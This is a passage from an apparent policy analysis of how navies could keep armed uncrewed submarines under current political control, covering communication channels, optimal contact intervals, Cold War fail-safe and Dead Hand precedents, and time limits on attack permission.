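| VLF, 50 bit/s | 12 seconds | 4.4 hours |
| Acoustic, 1,000 bit/s | 0.6 seconds | 13 minutes |
| Satellite, 64,000 bit/s | Under 0.01 seconds | 12.5 seconds |

Some orders that change targets are also short. Moving the boundary of a marked area takes only a few coordinates, and headquarters could order the vessel to "stop attacking merchant ships" by sending the number of an option that planners loaded before departure. Data on a ship the software has never seen would usually need the faster channels. A photograph would too, and the vessel would have to transmit it.

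If a recall order can fit on any channel, low bandwidth is not a good reason to leave it out. A navy can install a receiver for a 12-second order to stop, even if it reasonably decides that its vessel cannot send video from the deep ocean.

### Contact without a reply

In receive-only contact, the vessel picks up a broadcast but sends nothing back. Two-way contact also lets it confirm an order, report its position or send a query. A vessel that receives an order by ELF or VLF has to reply by another channel, usually after raising an antenna, and transmitting may help an enemy find it.

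Without an acknowledgement, headquarters can't tell whether a silent vessel has obeyed the recall, missed it or sunk. So State A could tell State B that it had sent the recall, but it couldn't promise that the submarine had stopped attacking. State B's captains would have to stay away until the submarine came home or its permission to attack expired.

Repeating the broadcast reduces the risk that the vessel misses an order. If the vessel has a 70% chance of receiving each transmission, and the transmissions are independent, it has a 97% chance of receiving at least one of three and a 99.8% chance of receiving at least one of five. In general, if the chance of receiving each transmission is q, the chance of receiving at least one of n is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

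The attempts are often not independent, though. A storm can spoil several broadcasts in a row, and a vessel that stays too deep misses them all. If there is a 5% chance that the receiver has failed, the chance of delivery cannot exceed 95%, however many times headquarters repeats the order. Sending the recall by both VLF and acoustic relays would guard against a fault in one receiver, but not against a crash in the software that checks the signature.

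### What fits an uncrewed submarine?

An XLUUV could carry a VLF receiver without much trouble. The loop antennas that Dea and colleagues built were one metre across, and an American XLUUV's hull is more than two metres wide. The receiver would also use little power. The hypothetical battery vehicle described earlier draws one kilowatt at 3.33 knots and runs for 15 days, and leaving a 20-watt receiver on throughout would shorten that by about seven hours. The main limit is depth, because the vehicle has to come within tens of feet of the surface to receive a signal.

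Towing a cable from deeper water takes more power. A cable 305 metres long and 1.7 centimetres thick has a surface area of about 16 square metres. With a typical friction coefficient of 0.004, it adds about 100 newtons of drag at 3.33 knots. If half the electrical power turns into useful thrust, the vehicle needs another 340 watts, and its endurance falls from 15 days to about 11. A bigger vehicle would lose a smaller share of its endurance, and any vehicle could use a shorter cable or reel it in between updates. But a crewless vessel has nobody aboard to free a jammed reel or a cable caught in the propeller.

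A satellite mast is practical, especially on Orca, which has to come up for air anyway. Acoustic modems are also practical, but they need another vessel or relay nearby. The best arrangement for stopping a lone attacker in the open ocean is probably a VLF receiver for short orders and a mast for everything else.

Navy leaders Stefany, Kilby and Smith (2021) told Congress in *Department of the Navy Unmanned Systems* that the Navy wanted systems able to operate with "infrequent human interaction". They listed communications among the technologies for uncrewed undersea vehicles that would need continued investment.

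### Excalibur and the trials of 2025

The best-known recent trial involved Excalibur, a British XLUUV 12 metres long. In July 2025, during Exercise Talisman Sabre, operators in Australia controlled it from more than 10,000 miles away while it was in British waters. The Royal Navy (2025) said the test had demonstrated communication with the vehicle while it was submerged.

The Australian Department of Defence (2025) gave a narrower account, reporting that Australia had transferred mission control of Excalibur back to Britain from Jervis Bay, south of Sydney. Neither government said which channel carried the commands under water, how deep the vehicle was or how long a message took.

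Sending a command most of the 10,000 miles was probably easy. Ordinary networks could have carried it from Jervis Bay to Britain in well under a second, and a local acoustic relay could have passed it to the vehicle. Although the trial is good evidence that the controller can be on the other side of the world, it does little to show that anyone could reach the same vehicle alone in mid-ocean, with no relay nearby.

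In a separate test during the same exercise, Australia, Britain, the United States and Japan used underwater sound to give an uncrewed vehicle tasks at sea. *Japan joins AUKUS partners to enhance underwater communications for unmanned systems* (Majumdar, 2025) reports both this test and the transfer of control. The acoustic test is closer to what a recall requires, because the partners sent instructions through the water. But the public accounts again give no range, data rate or failure rate.

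The Royal Navy took over Excalibur in December 2025 and plans sea trials until 2027, according to Barton in *UK's Submarine Delivery Agency hands Excalibur XLUUV over to Royal Navy*. In a more demanding trial, the Navy would send the vessel into the open ocean without a support ship, transmit a recall at a time not scheduled in its software, and publish how long the vessel took to carry it out.

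## How often should a submerged weapon make contact?

The more often a submerged weapon contacts headquarters, the less time it spends on stale orders, but every contact gives an enemy a chance to find it. A simple formula balances the two risks. With the illustrative numbers below, the best interval between contacts is about 19 days, or six days if a day on stale orders is ten times as harmful. The chance of exposure at each contact is the least well supported of these numbers, because no public figure for it exists.

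### How contact exposes a vessel

Depth hides a submarine from radar and from anyone watching the surface, but a radar operator or lookout may notice a mast it raises or a buoy it releases. If the vessel transmits, an enemy can locate it by taking bearings on the signal from two or more places and finding where they cross. The vessel may have to come shallower even to listen, and regular visits to the same depth or place make its track easier to predict.

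In the U-boat war, receiving an order did not reveal a boat's position, but transmitting could. Germany sent U-boats most of their orders by radio after they had left port. A US Navy history, *U-Boat Communications and U.S. Navy Communications Intelligence*, describes high-frequency broadcasts that headquarters repeated on very low frequency to make sure the boats received them. On 10 March 1943, U-336 reported by radio that it had sighted convoy HX-228. The British destroyer Harvester took a bearing on the signal, and the escort commander asked an American carrier to send an aircraft along that bearing.

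A bearing or a fix gave the hunters only an area to search. *Accuracy Studies of High Frequency Direction Finding Fixes*, which covers April 1943 to April 1945, groups fixes by their distance from the U-boat's true position, in bands ranging from within 25 miles to 76–100 miles.

### What is publicly known about detection

Submarines raise masts to communicate with their commanders, and any exposed mast is vulnerable to radar detection (Ousborne, Griffith and Yuan, 1997, *A Periscope Detection Radar*). The best public figure for this risk is in Shannon (2014), *A History of U.S. Navy Airborne and Shipboard Periscope Detection Radar*. An American airborne radar of the 1980s had a nominal 50% chance of detecting a small periscope 19 nautical miles away in moderate seas, with about one false alarm an hour.

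Shannon reports that, in practice, results varied widely in exercises in the early 1990s, partly because so much depended on the operator. Those exercises used an older version of the radar. The US Navy then developed software to detect periscopes automatically. The captain of a destroyer that tested it in 1998 credited it with most of the submarine detections in one exercise. NAVSEA's *USS Lake Champlain conducts light-off test of Periscope Detection and Discrimination Capability* (2016) describes a later test of automatic detection on a cruiser's radar.

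The Pentagon's weapons-testing office, DOT&E, also assessed a helicopter version of the radar in *MH-60R*. It judged the radar effective overall, but found that it produced many false detections in cluttered coastal waters. The radar could not detect a submarine that stayed below periscope depth. The detailed results are classified, as is the operational record of the Navy's airborne radars.

The 50% figure applies only when a radar is already searching within range. In the formula, p is the chance that any one contact exposes the vessel, so it also depends on how often an enemy is searching nearby. Suppose one aircraft is searching at a random point in a patch of sea 240 nautical miles square. A circle with a radius of 19 nautical miles covers about 2% of that area, so p is 2% times 50%, or 1%. Five aircraft searching separate areas would raise p to about 5%.

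This calculation shows where a figure like 1% could come from, but it isn't evidence that 1% is right for any real sea. It also leaves out ships, satellites and underwater sensors. CSIS's *Unmanned Underwater Vehicle (UUV) Systems for Submarine Detection*, a primer from a Washington think tank, warns that little has been published openly about the range of advanced sensors, and estimates it at anywhere from tens to thousands of kilometres.

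### Deriving the best interval

The formula uses the contact interval T and the change rate λ, both measured in days here, along with three other quantities:

- p is the chance that one contact exposes the vessel.
- C_d is the cost of being detected.
- C_s is the cost of each day on stale orders.

A vessel that makes contact every T days does so 1/T times a day on average, so exposure costs pC_d/T a day.

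The chance that a political change makes the orders stale during one interval is about λT, as long as λT is small. The change can come at any point in the interval, so on average the vessel has stale orders for the remaining T/2 days. That makes λT²/2 stale days per interval, or λT/2 for each day at sea. Adding the two costs gives:

average daily cost ≈ pC_d/T + λC_sT/2

The first term falls as T grows and the second rises. The total is lowest where its slope is zero, which means −pC_d/T² + λC_s/2 = 0. Solving for T gives the best interval, T*:

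T* = √(2pC_d/(λC_s))

Suppose λ is one change in 90 days, close to the rate found earlier for an order to attack Iranian warships in 2026. Suppose also that p is 1% and that being detected does as much harm as 200 days on stale orders. Then T* = √(2 × 0.01 × 200 × 90) = √360, or about 19 days. If each stale day does ten times as much harm, C_d/C_s falls to 20 days and T* falls to six days.

The table applies these numbers to a 90-day mission. Costs are in units of one stale day at the original price.

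| Contact interval | Chance of never being exposed | Average days on stale orders | Total cost, original price | Total cost, stale days ten times dearer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 40% | 0.5 | 180 | 185 |
| 6 days | 86% | 2.9 | 33 | 59 |
| 7 days | 88% | 3.4 | 29 | 60 |
| 19 days | 95% | 8.9 | 18 | 98 |
| No contact | 100% | 33 | 33 | 331 |

With the original penalty, daily contact is far worse than no contact. The formula exaggerates the gap because it counts every exposure separately, although an enemy can sink a vessel only once. Even if only the first exposure counts, daily contact still carries a penalty of about 120.

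Doubling or halving the best interval adds only 25% to the daily cost, and State A's ten-day interval would add about 21% compared with the 19-day optimum. T* is also not very sensitive to errors in p, because it varies with the square root of p. If p were 0.1% instead of 1%, T* would be six days, and if it were 10%, T* would be 60. The formula is less accurate for long intervals because λT is no longer small. An exact calculation gives 20 days instead of 19 when p is 1%, but 80 instead of 60 when p is 10%.

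Computer engineers use the same equation to decide how often a supercomputer should save its work. Saxena, Hukerikar and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function*, derive √(2T_fT_s) as the best interval between saves, where T_f is the average time between failures and T_s is the time each save takes. For the submarine, T_f becomes the 90 days between political changes, and T_s becomes the expected loss from one contact, equivalent to two stale days. Engineers can measure T_f and T_s, but a navy has to estimate every number in its version.

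### How old orders differ from wrong ones

Research on "age of information" is about how to keep a distant receiver up to date. *Age of Information* (Yates, Sun and colleagues, 2020) defines the age as the time since the creation of the newest update that the receiver holds. The age rises steadily and drops when a newer update arrives. With instant delivery and contact every T days, the average age is T/2, which is the T/2 in the formula.

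Irregular contact raises the average age of the vessel's orders. If Y is the time between updates and E means "average", the average age is E[Y²]/(2E[Y]). Contact every ten days gives an average age of five days. Alternating gaps of 5 and 15 days require the same number of contacts but give an average age of 6.25 days, because the vessel spends more of its time in the long gaps.

Age is still an imperfect measure for orders, since a ten-day-old order does no harm if nothing has changed. *The Age of Incorrect Information* (2019) proposes a measure that grows only while the receiver's information is wrong. That measure is closer to the harm from stale orders, which begins when a ceasefire takes effect rather than when the submarine dives.

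Another group of papers adds an enemy who tries to detect the messages. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2020), in *Covert Communications with Constrained Age of Information*, say theirs was the first to combine keeping updates recent with keeping transmissions hidden. In their model, a transmitter sends an update in some time slots and stays silent in others, while a "warden" tries to tell which are which. They found that a strict limit on age forces more frequent transmission and makes the link less covert. If the receiver decodes 80% of the updates, for example, sending in 25% of the slots gives an average age of five slots, while cutting that to two requires sending in 62.5% of the slots.

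That result points in the same direction as the submarine formula, but it is weak evidence of the size of the effect at sea because it comes from a mathematical model of a radio link whose sender needs to hide. In receive-only contact, the sender is a shore station that anyone can already find, and the submarine's risk comes from where it has to be to listen.

More recent work applies similar ideas to vehicles, including a flying drone in *Age of Information Minimization in UAV-Assisted Covert Communication* (2024). *Task-Oriented Sensing and Covert Transmissions for Collaborative Multi-AUV Systems* (2026) studies how underwater vehicles can learn when a message is worth the risk of detection. *Joint Optimization of Cooperation Efficiency and Communication Covertness for Target Detection* (2025) argues that in some tasks, including military reconnaissance, staying covert must take precedence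 over working together. That ranking is reasonable for a vehicle that only gathers information, but harder to defend for an armed one, because a missed message could lead it to sink a ship during a ceasefire.

### Testing the assumptions

The formula treats exposures as independent, but an enemy's search usually affects several contacts in a row. Suppose p is 10% on one mission in ten, when an enemy is searching the area, and zero on the others. The average is still 1%, but the chance of getting through 90 daily contacts unseen rises from 40% to 90%. On a mission when an enemy is searching, daily contact would almost certainly expose the vessel. Exposure can also raise p for later contacts, because an enemy who glimpses a mast may send more aircraft.

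A fixed schedule creates a similar problem if an enemy learns it, because p then varies from one contact to the next. *Balancing Timeliness and Privacy in Discrete-Time Updating Systems* (Sathyavageeswaran, Sarwate and colleagues, 2025) examines a different risk, an eavesdropper who sees when messages go out and tries to work out when the events behind them happened. Sending on a timer that ignored those events gave a better balance of freshness and privacy than tying each message to an event. This supports a steady broadcast from headquarters, which doesn't reveal when a government changed its mind, but it does not show that a steady schedule is safe for the vessel.

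The change rate also varies. At the wartime rate of 12 changes a year, T* falls from 19 days to 11. Each message could set the date of the next contact, so headquarters could shorten the interval when it expected more frequent changes.

The formula stops being useful when policy changes very often. Search engines face a similar problem in deciding how often to revisit web pages, and *Online Algorithms for Estimating Change Rates of Web Pages* (2020) notes that the best policy may ignore pages that change too often. In the submarine example, each contact is as bad as two days with stale orders. If policy changed every two days on average, a contact would give only about two days of correct orders, and the calculation would favour never making contact. Skipping a page does a search engine little harm, but the same result for a weapon is a reason not to send it.

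C_s, the cost of a stale day, is the hardest number to agree on. Suppose that detection costs a navy $100 million, mostly for the lost vessel. A ratio of 200 then means a stale day costs $500,000. If the vessel has a one-in-1,000 chance of wrongly attacking a ship on any stale day, the commander is in effect valuing a wrongful attack at $500 million. That might cover a frigate, but the public could reasonably add the lives of its crew and the risk of restarting the war. At $5 billion per wrongful attack, the best interval between contacts is six days.

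The harm from stale orders may also grow faster than their age. Yates and colleagues allow for this with penalties that rise with age, such as e^(0.2Δ) − 1, where Δ is the age. With Δ in days, information 20 days old is more than eight times as bad as information ten days old. Anyone who measured the harm this way would want to avoid long gaps between contacts, even if they were rare.

C_d should be lower for an uncrewed vessel than for a crewed submarine, because detection endangers no crew and the hull is cheaper. *Unmanned Vessels Threaten to Undermine the Sea-Based Deterrent* (Baker, 2024) describes uncrewed craft as low-cost and low-risk compared with conventional ones. If C_d is a tenth as large, T* is about a third as long, so a navy that copied the communication habits of its crewed submarines would leave its uncrewed ones out of contact for too long. This does not apply to a vessel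 whose capture would reveal valuable secrets or whose detection would give away a larger operation.

### Comparing the options

The table compares ways to update a vessel during 90 days at sea, again with one political change expected in that time. The exposure figures are assumptions chosen to show how the options differ.

| Option | Assumed exposure per contact | Expected contacts | Chance of never being exposed | Average days on stale orders |
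|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly two-way contact by mast | 1% | 13 | 88% | 3.4 |
| Weekly receive-only window | 0.1% | 13 | 99% | 3.4 |
| Daily receive-only window | 0.1% | 90 | 91% | 0.5 |
| Contact before each of three attacks | 20% | 3 | 51% | Up to 33, but orders are current at each attack |
| Contact only when headquarters signals a change | 1% | 1 | 99% | Near zero if every signal arrives |
| Weekly visit to a relay | 0.1% | 13 | 99% | 3.4 |
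| Three 30-day missions without contact | None | 0 | 100% | 13 |

Scheduled receive-only windows are the most practical way to get weekly updates. A vessel that only listens gives direction finders no signal to locate, and a recall is short enough for a VLF broadcast. p is probably lower than for two-way contact by mast, but no public data show that it is as low as 0.1%. If p were 0.1%, T* would be six days with the original penalty for a stale day and about two days with the higher one. Daily windows would then bring the total penalty to about three times the minimum in the first case, but only about 20% above the minimum in the second.

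**Contact before an attack** addresses the danger most directly, because old orders do little harm until the vessel acts on them. Headquarters could keep broadcasting a signed, dated message that the orders still stand. But the vessel would have to listen for it near a target that may carry a periscope-detection radar, so the table uses a much higher assumed p. The vessel could also lose the target while it waits. A ship moving at 15 knots travels 30 nautical miles during a two-hour broadcast cycle, and a slow XLUUV could not catch up.

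**Contact windows triggered by events** would avoid most of the wasted trips. With weekly contact and one change in 90 days, about 93% of windows bring no change. Search engines have a similar problem. *A Scalable Crawling Algorithm Utilizing Noisy Change-Indicating Signals* (2025) cites an estimate that up to 53% of their crawling traffic is redundant, and explains that some websites now send notices when a page changes. The undersea equivalent is an ELF signal that tells a submarine to come up. The United States gave up that system in 2004. A vessel waiting for such a signal can't distinguish "no news" from a broken receiver, so it would still need a scheduled window as a backup.

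**Relays** can supply weekly updates to a vessel that patrols a small area. Baker suggests that vehicles could also visit submerged data-transfer stations, though she calls real-time transmission from deep water a distant aspiration. In a square patrol area 100 kilometres on a side, a vessel at one corner would need about 20 hours at 3.33 knots to come within 10 kilometres of a central relay and return. That is acceptable once a week, but making the trip daily would take up most of the vessel's time. The relay may also be visible, and an enemy who finds it knows roughly where to look for the vessels that use it.

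**Shorter missions** need no contact at sea. The vessel gets a complete new set of orders each time it returns to port, including files too large for a slow radio channel. Splitting a 90-day mission into three reduces the average time on stale orders from 33 days to 13, but the vessel spends more of its time in transit. Week-long missions would work only close to port. At 3.33 knots, a vehicle covers about 560 nautical miles in a week, so it could go no further than 280 from port, even if it spent no time on station.

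If headquarters needs five days to prepare a new order, a vessel with a ten-day contact interval has stale orders for an average of ten days after a change. Daily contact cuts this to 5.5 days, and continuous contact could cut it only to five.

A navy could reasonably start with a weekly receive-only window and have the vessel check for a current confirmation before any attack if it can do so without losing the target. Daily contact is justified only if it is very unlikely to expose the vessel, or if the government considers a wrongful attack much worse than the loss of a machine.

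## Should silence mean continue or stop?

For a conventionally armed vessel on a mission of several weeks, a long silence should usually end its permission to attack, though it can keep patrolling and listening. The case for letting it attack despite the silence is strongest soon after its last contact with command, and when the target will not come within reach again.

Even with a good contact schedule, a storm can drown out a broadcast or a receiver can break, leaving the vessel to dive again with its old orders. Its commanders have to decide in advance what it should do then. Under positive control, the vessel may attack only after a current, affirmative order, so a missed message stops the attack. A continue-unless-recalled rule has the vessel carry out its mission unless someone tells it to stop, which means a cancelled attack can go ahead if the vessel misses the recall.

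| What the government now wants | Message missed under positive control | Message missed under continue-unless-recalled |
|---|---|---|
| The attack | The vessel fails to attack. | The vessel attacks, as intended. |
| No attack | The vessel holds its fire, as intended. | The vessel attacks wrongly. |

### The always/never dilemma

Nuclear planners faced this choice long before anyone designed an armed uncrewed submarine. Horowitz and colleagues call it the "always/never" dilemma, a phrase they take from the political scientist Scott Sagan. A nuclear force must always be ready to launch immediately, and must never launch by accident or without authority. Sagan considered it effectively impossible to meet both demands. A code lock, for example, makes an unauthorised launch harder but adds another way for a valid launch to fail.

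Positive control favours the "never" half of the dilemma, and continue-unless-recalled favours the "always" half. But "never" is about preventing accidents and unauthorised attacks by rogue officers, so it doesn't cover stale orders. Those safeguards would not have saved State B's frigate, because State A's president had approved the mission.

In current American nuclear doctrine, as Hays explains, "positive control" means that the weapons will always work as ordered, and "negative control" means that nobody can use them without the president's explicit permission. The terms are used here in an older and different sense, from the American bomber force of the 1950s.

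### Bombers that turned back

In 1958 the US Air Force feared that a Soviet attack could destroy its bombers on the ground before anyone decided to launch them. Its chief of staff set out a solution, called "Fail Safe", in a top-secret memorandum (Office of the Historian, *Memorandum From Chief of Staff, USAF, to the JCS*). Crews would take off on warning and fly towards their targets. If they had not received a "go" word by a certain point on the route, they would fly home.

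In tests, the "go" word reached 95% of the aircraft, so in a real war five out of 100 bombers would have turned back because they hadn't received it. If the rule had been to continue unless recalled, and the radios were equally reliable, about five bombers sent out on a false alarm would have flown on to the Soviet Union after headquarters had cancelled the attack.

The memorandum contrasted bombers with missiles, which "could not be turned back". Early-warning radars were likely to produce false targets, and the Air Force did not want to fire missiles at the Soviet Union in response to one. It was willing to launch bombers on a doubtful warning because the final decision could wait until they were in the air.

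President Eisenhower approved the system in 1958 under the name "Positive Control", according to the National Security Archive. That autumn, the Air Force kept nuclear-armed B-52s in the air continuously from a base in Maine. The Archive says headquarters sent the crews frequent routine messages that needed no answer, and had a different message to commit them to combat. A crew that kept hearing the routine messages also knew that its radio worked.

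The turnaround point was a backup. Time's *The Safety Catch On the Deterrent* explained that in a false alarm, headquarters would almost certainly recall the bombers long before they reached that point. The procedure lasted for decades. A crewman who stood alert from 1979 to 1983 said in Air & Space Magazine that his strike folder marked a "positive-control turnaround point" and four targets deep in the Soviet Union.

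This rule suited bombers because they could not wait long. Crews on Chrome Dome, the airborne alert of the 1960s, flew 24-hour missions, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Perils of Chrome Dome*. An uncrewed submarine can wait for weeks before it must either attack or go home, so its commanders have to set a deadline.

The Air Force also oversold the safeguard. It promised in the memorandum that it could put a force in the air "without the slightest risk" if the alarm proved false, but B-52s carrying nuclear weapons crashed in Spain in 1966 and Greenland in 1968. The safeguard made early launches more likely. The chief of staff trusted the turnaround rule to stop the alert bombers, so from 1 March 1958 he had them take off automatically in a defence emergency. A navy that trusts its go-codes might likewise send armed submarines to sea earlier in a crisis, and then have more of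 them out of contact when policy changes.

### Perimeter

Soviet planners worried most about the "always" half of the dilemma. They had concentrated the decision to launch in a few hands, so an American strike on Moscow might have killed everyone who could order retaliation. To prevent this from blocking a response, they built Perimeter, also known as "Dead Hand", which used rockets that would fly over the missile fields and broadcast launch codes to the surviving missiles.

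Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* lists three conditions for a launch without a direct order from the supreme commander:

1. Equipment confirms that communication with the supreme commander has failed.
2. Sensors record nuclear explosions on national territory.
3. The supreme commander has already given preliminary authorisation, probably early in the conflict.

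A command centre could then launch with its own codes. In Horowitz and colleagues' account, the system waited 15 minutes to an hour for an order to halt, then passed launch authority to duty officers in a bunker. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet missile officer, visited Perimeter's buried concrete bunkers in the early 1980s. West Hawaii Today (2012) also describes a handful of officers there who might have to decide whether to retaliate.

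Others describe a system that needed hardly anyone. Bruce Blair's *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (1993) drew on interviews with Russians who had designed and operated it. Once the general staff had activated a radio station near Moscow, he wrote, a small team carried out some mechanical procedures and the rest was automatic. He reconstructed a test on 13 November 1984 in which the station sent a launch order to a rocket at the Kapustin Yar range. The rocket relayed the order to a missile in Kazakhstan, which flew towards Kamchatka. American intelligence tracked both launches, 40 minutes apart, so the test is good evidence that the relay worked. It is much weaker evidence that sensors could have started the sequence, because the general staff started it that day. The Independent reported that other specialists at the time thought Blair's theory unlikely but possible.

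Soviet witnesses contradict one another about whether an automatic launch system was ever built. In December 1992 Varfolomei Korobushin, a retired general who had been responsible for the missile force's control systems, told an American interviewer that Russia had a system that would launch every remaining missile without anyone pushing a button. Asked whether an earthquake could trigger it, he said it was switched off except in a crisis. Hines, Mishulovich and Shull (1995), in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*, published his account along with one from Viktor Surikov, a missile engineer, who said that he and his staff had designed the automatic trigger but that the chief of the general staff had rejected it on Korobushin's own advice. The trigger "was never realized", according to Hines and colleagues. A third witness, General Andrian Danilevich, said the Soviet Union had explored such systems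 and stopped because they were too dangerous and unreliable (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009, *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*).

Surikov is more persuasive here than Korobushin. An engineer has little reason to invent the rejection of his own design, whereas Korobushin was telling an American that plans to attack the Soviet leadership would have been "futile". People probably kept the final decision, but the evidence is mostly old men's memories. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces reaches the same conclusion, but says that almost no information is available and that it relied partly on Blair's later work.

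The book also describes an early plan for Perimeter that was a pure case of continue-unless-recalled. The supreme commander could activate the system on the first signs of an attack, and it would launch automatically unless it received an order to stop within a set time. Planners dropped this version because the order to stop might fail. State A's submarine has the same flaw, though it endangers a frigate rather than a continent.

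Former Soviet officers also gave a reasonable argument for Perimeter, saying its purpose was to calm their own leaders by making retaliation certain, as Poseidon might. That argument applies only to a weapon of last resort against destruction, not to a submarine sent to sink warships. Even for nuclear weapons, the benefit comes with a risk. RAND treats "Dead Hand" falsely indicating an attack as one of three ways an inadvertent nuclear war could begin.

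An American equivalent, the advance authority that Eisenhower first gave his commanders, involved more people. The United States also had rockets that could broadcast launch orders, but someone had to decide to use them, according to The War Zone's *No, The United States Doesn't Have An Automatic "Dead Hand" Trigger*. In all these arrangements, as with Britain's letters of last resort, silence counted only alongside other signs of catastrophe.

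### How long should permission last?

Neither rule distinguishes an hour of silence from a month of it. A time limit does, and a short calculation shows how long it should be. Let B be the benefit of an attack that the government still wants, H the harm of an attack that it no longer wants, and t the time since the vessel last received orders. If order-changing events occur at a rate λ, the chance that none has happened is e^(−λt). On average, attacking is then worth:

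B × e^(−λt) − H × (1 − e^(−λt))

Holding fire is worth zero, so attacking pays only while this amount is positive. That requires e^(λt) to be less than 1 + B/H, which gives the limit:

t < ln(1 + B/H) / λ

The limit applies throughout the mission. If the contact interval T is shorter than the limit, a new message arrives in time unless something goes wrong. If T is longer, permission to attack should lapse before the next contact.

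| Value of a wanted attack compared with the harm of an unwanted one | λ of 0.6 a year (British prime ministers) | λ of one change in 90 days | λ of 12 a year (US orders in the Iran war) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal (B/H = 1) | 422 days | 62 days | 21 days |
| One-tenth (B/H = 0.1) | 58 days | 8.6 days | 2.9 days |
| One-hundredth (B/H = 0.01) | 6 days | 21 hours | 7 hours |

The ratio of benefit to harm matters as much as the politics. Once the harm is much larger than the benefit, a further tenfold increase in harm cuts the limit to about a tenth. For most targets, a ratio of one-tenth or less is more realistic than a ratio of one, because sinking one ship rarely decides a war but could restart it during a ceasefire.

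State A's submarine met the frigate six days after its last contact. With one change of orders in 90 days, there was a 94% chance that its orders still stood. If a wrongful attack does ten times as much harm as a wanted one does good, the formula sets a limit of 8.6 days and permits the attack. The formula may be right on average, but here it would allow the submarine to sink a ship that the government had promised to spare. The five-day limit suggested earlier would have saved the frigate, and it is the correct choice for a government that considers the harm of a wrongful attack about 17 times as great as the benefit of a wanted one.

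The calculation treats every policy change as permanent. If policy can switch back, old orders sometimes become right by accident, but this makes little difference at first, raising the 8.6-day limit only to nine days.

### When silence is evidence

The formula also assumes that silence reveals nothing. This is true between scheduled contacts, when no message is due. A missed message does reveal something, because some events make missed messages more likely.

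Suppose State A's headquarters confirms or changes the orders every ten days, and before each contact there is a 10% chance that the orders have changed. The vessel comes up and receives nothing. The table applies Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, to three invented situations.

| Likely cause of missed messages | Chance of silence if the orders stand | Chance of silence if they have changed | Chance that they have changed, given silence |
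|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty equipment or bad weather | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| Enemy jamming that stops when the war does | 50% | 5% | 1% |
| A strike that kills leaders and destroys transmitters | 5% | 50% | 53% |

If the harm is ten times as great as the benefit, attacking is worthwhile only when the chance of a change is below 9%. The vessel should therefore attack in the second situation and hold its fire in the third, although it has heard the same thing in both. In the third row, though, a strike on the leadership may change the authority behind the orders without changing the wish to fight. Iran, for example, went on fighting after Khamenei's death.

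Software could partly tell these cases apart. Jamming fills the receiver with strong noise, a destroyed transmitter leaves only natural background noise, and a self-test can reveal many internal faults. Other clues are less reliable. Distant explosions, for example, could come from continued fighting or, after a ceasefire, from crews clearing mines.

Combining several signs, as Perimeter did, reduces the risk of a false conclusion only if a single cause is unlikely to produce them all. Suppose communication fails by chance in one test out of 100 and the explosion sensors give a false alarm in one out of 1,000. If the two faults are independent, they coincide once in 100,000 tests. But a large earthquake could shake the sensors and cut the cables at once, so the American interviewer's question to Korobushin was a good one.

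### Could an enemy disarm the force by jamming?

Positive control gives an enemy an easy way to stop an attack. State B could jam the broadcasts or bomb the transmitter without finding a single submarine, and every vessel waiting for a go-code would hold its fire, perhaps while State B's invasion fleet crossed the marked area. An enemy has to hunt submarines one at a time, but the loss of one shore station could keep all of them from firing on the first day of a war.

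Continue-unless-recalled removes this incentive. Jamming would not save State B's ships, and after a ceasefire State B would want the recall to get through and could help deliver it. But the recall might still not get through. Jammers from the war might still be running when State A sends it, and a military faction that opposed the ceasefire or a third country that wanted the war to continue could block it deliberately.

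Silence also does less harm than the jamming objection implies, because a vessel that holds its fire is still armed and hidden, and it can attack as soon as one valid message arrives. If State B blocks 80% of daily broadcasts at random, it has only an 11% chance of blocking ten in a row. State B has to keep jamming for as long as the submarines are at sea, and a jammer reveals its position whenever it transmits. Jamming very low frequencies across an ocean would probably take a transmitter nearly as large as the shore station itself, so bombing the station would be easier. State A could then switch to aircraft that carry transmitters.

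How much a delay matters depends on the target, and the time-limit formula can include this. Let r be the chance that the vessel could still carry out the attack after its next contact. Holding fire now gives up only the remaining share of the benefit, so the limit becomes:

t < ln(1 + (1 − r)B/H) / λ

With one change in 90 days and a B/H of 0.1, an 80% chance of a second opportunity (r = 0.8) cuts the limit from 8.6 days to 1.8. A pier will still be there next week, so r is close to 1 and the vessel should almost always wait. If the target is a fleet that will pass only once, r is zero and the original limit applies.

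The military case for continuing during silence is therefore strong in a short, decisive battle. An invasion might succeed or fail within a week, so a submarine that waited ten days for permission to attack would be nearly useless. But State A can prepare for such a battle without letting its submarines attack for a whole mission. It can send the go order while its transmitters still work and set the permission to expire a few days later.

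### Mixed rules for a mission of weeks

Oktenli's idea of separate permissions suits a long silence because the silence can end the permission to attack without ending the others. That permission has to be checked before the submarine fires, because a torpedo, unlike a bomber, usually can't be recalled.

One practical design is **dated consent**. With each message, headquarters permits attacks for a fixed time, say two days, after which the vessel only watches. If contact occurs every ten days and orders change about once every 90 days, an attack at a random moment within the two days has about a 1% chance of being based on stale orders. If permission lasted the full ten days, the chance would be about 5%. The drawback is that the vessel can attack for only a fifth of its patrol, though headquarters can reduce this problem by timing its consent for when it expects targets.

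A second design is **narrowing authority**, in which the list of permitted targets shrinks as the silence continues. State A might judge that B/H is 0.01 for supply ships, 0.1 for warships and 1 for a warship firing missiles at State A's coast. At a rate of one change in 90 days, the vessel could attack supply ships for 21 hours after last contact, any warship for 8.6 days, and a warship firing at the coast for 62 days. Such missile fire is also some evidence that the war is still on.

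This approach keeps more of the submarine's military value but is harder to build. Recognising a missile launch from under water is more difficult than recognising a type of hull, so the vessel would have to judge most accurately when it had been out of contact the longest. The approach would also not have saved the frigate, which crossed the area on the sixth day. Dated consent is much easier to test because it needs only a clock and a valid signature. It is the better choice unless a delay would be disastrous.

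The vessel also needs instructions for a silence that never ends. The obvious instruction is to go home, as it was for the bombers, but after a long silence its own side's defences might mistake it for an enemy, or the enemy might hold the port. Waiting in a preset deep-water area avoids both problems for a while and lets the vessel save energy and keep listening. When its energy runs low, it still has to go home or make its weapons permanently harmless.

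An enemy can exploit any time limit. If State B learned that permission lasted two days, it could jam one broadcast, wait two days and send its fleet through. State A could keep the limit secret or vary it from message to message. After a ceasefire, however, State B's captains would need to know the limit to work out when the sea was safe again.

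## Can an old order be more legitimate than a new one?

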